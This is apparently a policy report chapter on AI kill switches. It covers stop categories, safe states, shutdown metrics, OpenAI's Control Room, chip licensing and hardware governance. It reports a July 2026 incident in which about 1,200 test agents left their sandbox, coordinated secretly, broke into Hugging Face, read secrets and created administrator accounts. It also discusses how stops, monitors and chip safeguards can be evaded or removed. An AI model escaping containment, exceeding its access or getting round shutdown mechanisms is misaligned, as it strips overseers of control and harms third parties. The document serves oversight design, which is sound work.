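The power to stop an agent may also be divided. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes an agent's authority to act for someone, which that person can revoke, from its operation, which whoever runs the agent can end. A complete stop requires both. The travel agency can cancel the payment card it gave its agent, but the agent will keep running until the company stops it. Stopping the agent alone would leave the card usable by anyone who had copied its number.

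### Emergency stops on machines

Factory machines have had emergency stops for a long time, and engineers have agreed on what these must do. The international standard ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop itself, while IEC 60204-1 covers the electrical equipment of machines and defines three categories of stop:

- **Category 0** cuts the power to the moving parts immediately, and they come to rest on their own.
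- **Category 1** uses power to bring the machine to rest under control, and then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. The designer chooses whichever leaves the machine in a safer state. A heavy saw blade may spin for a long time after it loses power, so it's safer to brake it before cutting the power. A crane that lifts scrap metal with an electromagnet drops its load if someone cuts the power.

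Three other rules in ISO 13850 apply well to AI. An emergency stop overrides every other command. Resetting it must not restart the machine, so somebody has to decide separately to restart it. The emergency stop must also supplement guards and other protective measures, not replace them.

Unlike a saw, an AGI might try to keep running. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) warned against assuming that people can always stop an AGI by powering down its hardware, because a system that understands its situation could find ways to prevent this.

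### What is a safe state for an agent?

Stopping an agent isn't always safe. Suppose an agent is paying a $40,000 invoice, and someone stops it after it has sent the instruction to the bank but before the bank has replied. The company's staff don't know whether the money has gone, so they risk paying twice if they resend the instruction and not paying at all if they don't. In a safe state, the bank has made either one payment or none, and the staff can find out which. Payment software can achieve this by giving each instruction a unique number, so that the bank ignores a repeat. The company can then stop the agent at any moment, as in category 0.

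A clinical task is harder to stop safely. Suppose an agent adjusts a diabetic patient's insulin pump every few minutes. If the agent stops and the pump continues at the last rate, the patient's blood sugar may fall dangerously low, but switching off the pump would also soon be dangerous. A reasonable safe state is for the pump to return to a rate a doctor set in advance and for an alarm to call a nurse. The specification then has to include the nurse, because the state is safe only if someone responds to the alarm.

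An agent repairing a hospital's network might disconnect a faulty link, change its settings and reconnect it. If someone stops the agent between the first and last steps, the hospital stays offline, and engineers may lose the connection they need to fix it. Some routers restore their old settings unless someone confirms the new ones within a few minutes, so they would undo the change if the agent were stopped halfway through.

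In all three cases, something other than the agent puts the system in a safe state. This matters because a category 1 stop gives the machine time to finish safely, and people may be stopping an agent because they don't trust it. For routine maintenance, an operator could reasonably let an agent complete its current task. In an emergency, ordinary software or a person should make the system safe instead, as the simple controller in the water tank example does when it switches off the pump whatever the AI requests.

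### Six things to measure

A regulator could turn "has a working kill switch" into a specification by setting limits on six quantities:

- **Time to detect** runs from the first harmful action until a person or monitoring system recognises it.
- **Time to decide** runs from that point until a person or an automatic rule orders a stop.
- **Time to execute** runs from the order until the last targeted copy or agent stops.
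- **Coverage** is the share of running copies or agents that the stop reaches.
- **False activations** are unnecessary stops, counted per year or per million jobs.
- **Recovery** is the share of dependent services that reach a safe state, and the time they take to work again.

The first three add up to the time during which the system can do harm. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI published targets for the first two in a technical report. It wants to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, it expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's newer stop system, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision. The total is one hour and 35 seconds, and execution takes about 1% of it. OpenAI is trying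 to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but halving the time to decide would save about 25 times as much. The hour doesn't include any time before the monitor notices the problem.

Faster decisions tend to mean more false activations. Suppose one job in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of dangerous jobs but flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a million jobs, it flags 99 dangerous and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in eleven is genuine.

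Stopping the job at every alarm may still be right. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is genuine, *H* the harm that stopping would prevent if the alarm is genuine, and *C* the cost of an unnecessary stop. Stopping is worthwhile on average if *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*). If pausing one test costs $10,000 and an attack would cost $10 million, staff should pause whenever the probability is above 0.1%. If the only available stop would shut down a service at a cost of $100 million, they should wait until the probability is above about 91%. This is probably the strongest reason to build many small switches as well as a large one, because staff can justify using the small ones on weaker evidence.

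Detection also costs money when nothing is going wrong. OpenAI's monitoring for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Recovery from a shutdown depends partly on people outside the company that developed the model. After the suspension of Fable 5, the law firm Steptoe warned clients not to let anything critical depend on a single model. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, advises firms to list every model they use and the processes that rely on it, and to prepare a fallback for the most important ones. A developer could meet its own limits for stopping a model and still leave a hospital without a service it needed, so a regulator would have to put some of the duties on the hospital.

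### How a central stop works

OpenAI announced Control Room on 9 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. It controls the company's research jobs, such as training experiments and tests. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code asks Control Room for an identification number, which links the job to an approved safety case.
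2. The code attaches this number to every request it sends to the model.
3. Before answering, the inference engine, which runs the model, asks Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses permission, and the engine produces no more output for that job.

The engines handle too many requests to check each one afresh, so they reuse recent answers for a short time. As a result, a stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect. If 1,200 agents each acted once every five seconds, they could take about 8,400 more actions in that time.

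Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engines reject all requests until it works again, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. This makes it harder to escape a stop by attacking the stop system, but makes false activations more likely. If Control Room were down for 0.1% of the year, every job it covers would stop for almost nine hours. OpenAI has applied Control Room to all research on its frontier models and uses separate tools to take down the models it serves to customers.

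After a job is stopped, its own code keeps running. The model can't give that code new instructions, but a file transfer that an agent started a minute earlier may still finish, so someone has to bring everything outside the model to a safe state.

### Stopping a model in several regions

The Indian Express (2026) points out that there isn't a single plug to pull, because AI systems run in many data centres with backup systems that preserve their work during an outage. Suppose a company runs 300 copies of a model in each of three regions, and its customers run another 100 copies on their own servers. To stop the model everywhere, the company has to take roughly these steps:

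1. **Refuse new requests from users.** This protects the public entrance, but agents already inside the company's network may have another route to the model.
2. **Withdraw permission from the inference engines.** If one region has lost its connection to the central system, the order won't arrive. Its engines stop only if their permission expires on its own, as it does in a system that fails closed.
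3. **Turn off automatic recovery.** Cloud software replaces copies that fail, sometimes in another region, and it can't distinguish a deliberate stop from a fault. Engineers must change the number of copies it tries to maintain, or it will restart the model.
4. **Revoke the agents' credentials and stop their programs.** Otherwise a program that an agent wrote yesterday may run again tonight.
5. **Find the sub-agents.** An agent can hand part of its work to another agent, which may use a different company's model. The first company can't stop that model, so it needs a record of which agent started which, and a contact at the other company.
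6. **Reach the copies on customers' servers.** The company may have to telephone the customers and ask, unless it has built in some means of stopping these copies remotely.
7. **Lock the backups.** Stored weights do nothing by themselves, but a routine recovery procedure could put them back into service.

If the first five steps work perfectly, the company has stopped all 900 of its own copies and could report 100% coverage, but the figure is 90% if the customers' copies are counted too. The specification therefore has to define what counts as a running copy and who keeps the list of copies. Nobody has such a list for an open-weight model. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI also runs on phones and laptops, and that people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down.

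### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that it meant to keep isolated. Agents running on these models gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates, with times in UTC:

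| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to a hacking test, but the on-call team advises that there is no need to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
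| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | An alert arrives at 12:03, and staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents and blocks new launches of the test |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all jobs using the main model's family |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference on the main model and those derived from it |
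| 29 July | Staff find and shut down another version of the model that they had missed |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to recognise that its own agents were involved. The attack had ended a week earlier, so even an instant kill switch would have been too late to stop it. Activity had fallen after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues don't know. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

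Slow detection is only part of the explanation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, people looked into an alert, found that agents in a test were misusing an internal service, and decided to let the test continue. Pausing one test would have caused little disruption, so by the rule above, even a small probability of serious harm would have justified it. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

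OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident in detail, and an alert is useful only if someone acts on it. The new rule that staff must pause a suspicious activity unless they can show that the alarm is false seems to address what went wrong on 27 June more directly.

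The decision was slow again on 19 July, when five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stops. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An attacker who can interfere with monitoring may go undetected for longer, so a slow decision can also make the next stop harder.

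A kill switch that reaches 99% of 1,200 agents leaves 12 running. If each agent independently has a 99.9% chance of stopping, there is about a 70% chance that at least one continues. A 95% chance of stopping them all requires about a 99.996% chance of stopping each one. The few left running could have a disproportionate effect, because more than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of a single agent's first message.

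The reported shutdown of the model family had been incomplete for six days when staff found the remaining version on 29 July. That version handled little traffic, so measuring the shutdown by the share of requests stopped would have made it look almost perfect. But the version was a complete set of weights, and anyone with access could have run more copies of it.

OpenAI also had to clean up what the agents had left behind, because stopping the models would not have removed it. In the first hours of 20 July, staff shut down six groups of programs the models had set up, disabled 311 storage areas agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created.

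A restart needs its own conditions. In early July, for example, OpenAI resumed the tests two days after taking the compromised service offline, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again. Staff had blocked the route they knew about, but the agents found another. At that point, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand why the message board mattered. OpenAI now reviews each kind of work separately before letting the affected models run again.

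### Other stops and failures in 2026

OpenAI had a better result with another model, trained to work on a task for a long time. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught, and OpenAI paused access. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company then built tests from these failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and restored limited access. Few people were using the model, so pausing it caused little disruption and OpenAI could act early.

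The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's agents also probed or hacked government websites in several countries, including India, Australia, Canada and the United States. The company later paused training of its most advanced models, a spokesperson told the Associated Press (*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026). Pausing training prevents a model from becoming more capable, but it doesn't stop agents that are already running.

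Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* briefly mentions a start-up that paused its testing after its kill switch failed to stop an agent. Without details of what failed, this is weak evidence about kill switches in general.

### Testing a switch by drill

The simplest drill is a discussion. OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises, according to Tom's Hardware. A discussion can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to order a stop at three in the morning, but it doesn't test whether servers in Asia would shut down when the order is given.

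To measure coverage, a company could start harmless test agents throughout its systems without telling the people who will respond. An inspector then orders a stop and counts the test agents still running. If there are 3,000 test agents and all of them stop, the inspector can be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that coverage is above 99.9%. This estimate holds only if the test agents are a fair sample of the real ones, so some should run on obscure versions of the model, some as sub-agents and some in a region that has lost contact with the central system.

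The inspector needs a different drill to test detection and decision. A harmless agent imitates forbidden behaviour, and the inspector times how long someone takes to order a stop. Staff shouldn't know the date, or they will respond faster than usual. OpenAI is adding decoys and automated probes to its research systems, and these would test detection regularly. The inspector can also switch off the stop system to check that the engines refuse requests. Another test is to interrupt agents at random moments during simulated payments or repairs and see whether the surrounding software reaches a safe state.

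Babcock and colleagues proposed an adversarial test in 2016, in which a security researcher takes the AI's place inside its test environment and tries to get out. They also wanted automatic tripwires that shut the AI down and that the AI can't remove or examine in detail, a way to restore the hardware to a clean state after each test, and a guarantee that experiments running at the same time can't communicate. OpenAI's environment lacked that guarantee in July 2026.

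Most companies that use agents are further behind. According to ITPro, a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks found that 79% of organisations lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had predicted 60% for 2026. The company sells security products and benefits from alarming results, but even a much lower figure would mean that many customers depend on the developer to stop an agent for them.

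The developers' ability to halt their systems is also recent. When OpenAI published its technical report in August 2026, it was still building the tools to find and halt tests across the company, and it announced Control Room less than three months later. Control Room's 35-second limit applies to one research job after someone has ordered a stop. An outside inspector could test whether the limit still holds when a network connection has failed, thousands of jobs have to stop together, or agents have obtained an administrator's credentials.

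## What would make a kill switch non-removable

A company can pass every drill and remove its kill switch the next day. The Future of Life Institute therefore wants the switch to be non-removable, but its standards don't specify who must be unable to remove it. Someone with enough access, time and money can defeat almost any safeguard, so a regulator can test for non-removability only after naming the parties the switch must withstand and estimating the resources each could use against it.

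### Non-removable by whom?

Five parties matter most:

- **The AI system** can use whatever software, credentials and people it can reach. That may be more than its developer intended. During the Hugging Face incident, agents created their own administrator accounts.
- **A user** of a commercial service can send requests and read the answers, and usually nothing else.
- **A thief of the weights** has a copy of the model and can run it on hardware of his choice. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the same powers legally.
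- **The developer** controls the weights, the code around them and often the servers. It can rewrite anything it wrote.
- **A state that holds the chips** can add laboratories, years of work and the power to compel engineers to help. It may have bought the chips, smuggled them in or seized a data centre on its own territory.

A kill switch that the developer can remove, but users and the AI system can't, would prevent many accidents. But a regulator who wants to stop a company against its will needs a switch that the developer can't remove either. OpenAI's Control Room doesn't meet this requirement because OpenAI writes the inference engines that check for Control Room's permission, and could release a version without that check.

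An engineer could put the switch in the weights, in the software that serves the model, in the chips, or in the supply of computing power and electricity. The table shows which parties would be unable to remove it from each place.

| Where the switch is | AI system | User | Thief of the weights | Developer | State that holds the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Only if it can't retrain or replace itself | Yes, if the weights stay private | Briefly | No | No |
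| Serving software | Yes, unless it gains an administrator's access | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chip | Yes, unless it can exploit a flaw in the firmware | Yes | Only if he needs chips of this kind | Yes, if somebody else holds the key | Until it defeats the tamper protection |
| Compute and power supply | Yes, unless copies run elsewhere | Yes | Only if he depends on a supply the authority controls | Yes, if an outside authority controls the supply | No |

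### Weights and serving software

A developer could train a model to stop whenever it receives a certain signal. Someone who stole the model's weights wouldn't have to remove this switch, because they could avoid sending the signal. A restraint in the weights is useful against a thief only if it works without a signal and survives retraining.

Ordinary safety training usually doesn't survive fine-tuning, in which a short, inexpensive round of further training can undo a model's refusals. In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates such attacks and adjusts the weights until the simulated attacks fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported promising results with this method. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) found that modest changes to the attack could defeat it.

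Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training from the start has given longer-lasting protection. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the missing subject, over ten times more than models with earlier protections had withstood.

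The attack took little computation. Training uses roughly six FLOP per weight per token, so the total was about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, so it would need three and a half hours at full speed, or perhaps ten at a realistic speed. The protection might deter a hobbyist, but a group able to steal a frontier model could probably obtain far more computation. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. A model without knowledge of pathogens can still do everything else, so even perfect filtering would protect against only one kind of misuse and would not provide a way to stop the model.

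Users can't remove a switch in the serving software because they have no access to it. A regulator could make the switch harder for the developer to remove by requiring an outside party to approve every change to the stop code. Remote attestation would show whether the servers still ran the approved version. But the developer could copy the weights to servers outside the scheme. To prevent that, the regulator needs either to know about every server or to have chips that won't run without permission.

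### How a chip could require a licence

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip or its firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, that limits or reports how people use it. Most designs for a kill switch in hardware don't rely on an order to stop. The chip stops by default unless it keeps receiving permission to run. A typical design has six parts:

1. **A secure processor.** The manufacturer builds a small extra processor into the device, and the AI chip can't work without it. The processor contains a secret key unique to that chip.
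2. **A signed licence.** A licensor, such as a national authority, writes a short message that allows this chip to run for a set period, and signs it with a secret key of its own. The secure processor can check the signature but can't produce one.
3. **A clock or usage counter.** The licence ends after a certain time or a certain number of operations.
4. **Renewal.** The secure processor sends the licensor a new random number, and the next licence must include it. This prevents the chip's owner from reusing an old licence.
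5. **Remote attestation.** The secure processor signs a report on the chip's firmware, and the licensor compares it with the approved version before renewing the licence.
6. **Tamper evidence.** A sealed enclosure reveals attempts to open it. In stricter designs, the processor also erases its keys when it detects one, and the chip never works again.

The licensor stops the chip by withholding the next licence. The owner can't prevent this by unplugging the network cable, because a disconnected chip receives no renewals either.

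*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, examines a form of this called offline licensing. The chip doesn't need a permanent connection, because someone can deliver its licences by hand. The paper also considers a mechanism that lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with a fixed set of other chips. This would make it hard to combine chips from many small purchases into a cluster large enough to train a frontier model, but it wouldn't stop a model that was already running.

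*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out that much of the necessary technology already exists in commercial devices. However, it concluded that the technology would have to become considerably more secure before governments could rely on it against a determined state. Aguirre also points to the security features in phones, and wants similar features in AI chips to enforce his limits on computation. In his version, the hardware works only while it keeps receiving cryptographic tokens, which serve the same purpose as short-term licences.

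In an emergency, a kill switch works much better if the licence runs on a clock than on a counter of operations, because an owner can make a fixed number of operations last longer by slowing the chip down. Suppose a licence allows an H100 to perform 8.64 × 10^19 operations, which is 24 hours of work at full speed. An owner who runs the chip at a tenth of that speed can keep it going for ten days. A counter suits a cap on training, because it limits total computation and is harder to manipulate than a clock.

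A licence also applies to a chip, not a model. If a dangerous model runs on 5,000 of a cloud company's 100,000 chips, and the licensor doesn't know which 5,000, it has to stop all of them. Attestation could solve this if it identified the model as well as the firmware. Nvidia's current service checks that a chip runs approved firmware, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*, a Russian report on the company's monitoring software. That check doesn't identify the model the chip is running.

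### A 24-hour licence in an emergency

Suppose 100,000 chips have 24-hour licences, each chip renews at the last moment, and the renewals are spread evenly over the day. At noon the licensor stops renewing licences to shut all the chips down. Each chip keeps running until its licence expires, which takes up to 24 hours and 12 on average. At six in the evening, 75,000 chips are still running. If every chip renewed at midnight instead, stopping renewals at five past midnight would leave all of them running for almost a full day.

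A shorter licence stops the chips sooner but makes a fault at the licensor more dangerous. With the staggered 24-hour licences, a six-hour outage there would stop a quarter of the chips. With one-hour licences, the same outage would stop every chip within the first hour, including those that hospitals and banks depend on.

Renewing licences early helps chips keep running during outages. Let *L* be the length of the licence and *R* the time remaining when the chip renews. No chip stops during an outage shorter than *R*, but a revoked chip keeps running for between *R* and *L*, or (*L* + *R*)/2 on average. If chips renew their 24-hour licences halfway through, they can survive a 12-hour outage, but the average delay after a stop order rises from 12 hours to 18. No choice of numbers avoids this trade-off, because a chip that receives no renewal can't distinguish a fault from a decision to stop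 it. If it can survive a six-hour outage, it can also run for six hours after the licensor decides to stop it.

A sensible design would therefore also include a signed stop order. Connected chips would obey it within seconds, and chips whose owners had blocked it would stop later, when their licences expired. The licensor could then choose fairly long licences, because the delay would affect only uncooperative owners. But a regulator most needs the switch for those owners, and a day is a long time when an AI is breaking into other systems. A day's delay is a smaller part of the problem when detection is slow. OpenAI, for example, took nine days to recognise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

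### Chips that rival states could trust

A government is unlikely to depend on chips that a rival can turn off. Aarne and Petrie (2025) look for ways to solve this problem in *Part III* of a report series for ARIA. The series proposes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), in which a "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-resistant enclosure makes verifiable claims about what an AI chip has done and will do. The guarantees are flexible because the parties can update the rules after installing the chips.

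Aarne and Petrie expect states to distrust existing designs, since a designer can hide a weakness that reviewers will not find. A joint design would make this harder, because engineers from each side would have to justify every choice to the other. If states can't cooperate on a joint design, each of two blocs could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every operation would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Nested enclosures, one from each bloc, would protect the mechanism that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which they consider tolerable.

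Duplication prevents one bloc from secretly allowing a forbidden use, because the other bloc's processor would disagree. But it seems to make it easier for a bloc to secretly stop its rival's chips, because a bloc that had hidden a flaw in its own processor could trigger a false disagreement and lock them. Aarne and Petrie recognise a similar danger in having each bloc build the safeguards for the other's chips. They think this could work for the enclosure but not for the guarantee processor, since a bloc could misuse the licence mechanism to restrict its rival.

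The factories need supervision too. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors from each bloc watch production, that finished devices go to customers at random, and that specialists take apart about one device in 1,000. If an attacker slips 1,000 compromised devices into production, the specialists have a 63% chance of examining at least one. With 3,000 compromised devices, the chance rises to about 95%. Sampling works reasonably well against someone who wants to train a model secretly on thousands of chips. But as Aarne and Petrie note, copying a powerful model out of the protected system may require only one compromised device, and the chance of sampling that device is 0.1%.

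### Old chips, foreign chips and stolen keys

Nobody can add a secure processor to a finished chip. Firmware updates can provide some of its functions, and recent chips already have more of these functions than older ones. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia's monitoring software works on three generations of chips but offers cryptographic attestation only on the newest two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Aarne and Petrie would register and supervise the remaining stock, but would probably exempt consumer graphics cards.

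They accept that malicious people could still obtain small amounts of unsupervised computing power, but argue that the most powerful models would remain under control. This argument is more convincing for training models than for running them. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, chips sold before the rule will make up only an eighth of it after three years, even if none wears out. But there will still be just as many of them, and they will still be able to run a stolen model.

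Licences also fail if a developer can buy good chips from a country that doesn't require licences. Aguirre thinks enforcement is feasible because only a handful of companies make specialised AI hardware. That gives the countries involved an advantage while the market stays concentrated. A state that expects its imported chips to stop working has a strong reason to make its own, so demanding a kill switch may shorten the time for which the switch is useful. Restricting exports of chipmaking equipment could extend that time, but an agreement between the main producers would be better.

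Physical tampering is the obvious method for a state that already has the chips. According to Aarne and Petrie, designing physical defences is a much less established science than cryptography and harder to verify formally. This limits what Tegmark and Omohundro's provably compliant hardware could guarantee, because a proof about a chip's logic does little to establish whether someone can open the enclosure and alter the chip.

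The usual reply is that defences only need to make tampering with each chip take a lot of work. If a specialist needs a week per chip, 10,000 chips take about 190 person-years, and an operation that large is hard to hide from foreign intelligence agencies. This doesn't hold if the attackers find a flaw in the first chip that they can exploit in all the others through software. So each chip needs its own secret key, and the system must be able to withdraw approval from a flawed version of the firmware.

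The licensor's signing key is also a target. A thief who copies it can issue licences for ever, which amounts to removing the switch from every chip, and an attacker who destroys it can stop every chip. Both risks are smaller if several organisations hold separate keys and a licence needs signatures from, say, three of five. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of losing control of its key in a given year, the chance that an attacker gets three keys that year is about one in 100,000. The chance that three organisations are unavailable when a licence is due is equally small if each is independently unavailable 1% of the time.

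Independence is again the weak assumption, because all five key holders might use the same security product. Their political refusals aren't independent either. If three of the five belong to one alliance, they can agree to stop everyone else's chips. The manufacturer's firmware-signing key needs the same protection, since anyone who controls it could replace the firmware that checks the licences.

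### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, rejected the idea of building kill switches into chips in August 2025. China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained a backdoor, a hidden means of access, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. Some American policymakers were asking for controls that could disable chips remotely. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded to both in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He denied that Nvidia's chips had backdoors or kill switches and argued that they never should.

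Reber mainly argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Good security uses several layers so that no one flaw can bring down a system, whereas a built-in switch gives attackers one mechanism that disables everything. He compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He adds that Nvidia's processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. His historical example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and customers didn't trust it. Nvidia would rather offer optional software that the owner controls.

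Limiting the switch to chips for AI data centres would only partly solve the problem of the scanners and radar, because hospitals and airports also use software that runs in data centres. Splitting the signing key among several organisations reduces the danger of a single point of failure. Nvidia already has central keys. Its attestation service relies on the company's own root certificates, and anyone who stole its firmware signing key could produce malicious firmware that its chips would accept. But a licence system would create a new danger, because an attack on the licensor could stop chips everywhere without their owners installing anything.

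The Clipper Chip is good evidence that a mandatory mechanism is hard to design well, which is a slightly different conclusion from Reber's. Its best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while preventing the government from reading their messages. Users could therefore remove the mechanism, but this flaw didn't let outsiders in.

No non-removable kill switch can satisfy Reber's demand that the owner stay in control, because the owner would have to be able to disable it. The disagreement is about who should have the final say over a powerful machine. Nvidia's position is reasonable for ordinary computing, where a faulty or abused kill switch would probably do more harm than the misuse it prevents. The balance may be different for an AGI that could cause a catastrophe, a case Reber doesn't discuss.

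### From remote shutdown to location checks

Nvidia has since moved towards tracking chips, but not towards shutting them down. Its Fleet Intelligence software collects data from chips in different data centres and can show where they are. Jacobs reported in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software could not disable a chip and that smugglers could decline to install it. In early November 2026, Nvidia made the software a condition for becoming an official cloud partner in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

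On 30 November Nvidia went further, announcing that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it currently covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for refusing.

Location checks can use the speed of light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the chip answers with a signed proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the answer within 4 milliseconds of sending its signal, the chip can't be more than 400 km away, because the time covers the trip both ways. A chip in Shenzhen, about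 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem nearer without extracting its secret key and giving it to an accomplice close to the server. The check therefore depends on the same tamper protection as a licence.

American lawmakers are interested in chips' location because of smuggling. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. Senator Tom Cotton's *Chip Security Act*, introduced in May 2025, would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. It would also have required the Commerce Department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could have led to a kill switch, and to make any methods it judged appropriate compulsory within two years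 of finishing the study.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced its version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In June the sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered a longer text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), nothing in the section directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The text also does not direct the department to require physical hardware changes for location checks, or to apply any of the rules to chips inside the United States.

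An exporter could satisfy Huizenga's definition of a chip security mechanism with periodic inspections or inventories, without adding any new technology to the chip. That weakens the warning in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* that compulsory location verification could itself make chips less secure. But inspections every few months are far too slow for an emergency stop. The text also lets the department waive the requirements if they would unduly burden American companies, and if foreign chips without such mechanisms had become too plentiful for other export controls to deal with the problem.

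The Chip Security Act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring on chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Nothing in her account suggests that the government could turn a chip off. The Senate put the act into its version of the defence bill, and Eastland reports that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to include it in the final package. The act isn't law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

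If the final text resembles Huizenga's, the Act might lead to some of what a licence system needs, but wouldn't guarantee it. Exporters could rely on inspections instead of chips that can prove their identity, and the department could choose whether to keep a record of where the chips are. The Act wouldn't create the licence, and because its purpose is to stop smuggling, it wouldn't cover chips in the United States, where American companies do much of their frontier training.

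### If every built-in switch fails

People can also stop a computer from outside. Data centre staff can cut its power and turn off the backup generators, a utility can disconnect the building, and network operators can isolate it. These measures need no cooperation from the AI or its developer and work on any chip, including old and foreign ones, but they also stop everything else in the building.

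Outside measures work best on large training clusters, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. A copy of a model on a few servers may draw no more power than a small office. If an AI had spread copies to thousands of such places in many countries, the authorities would have to find each one or use much cruder methods.

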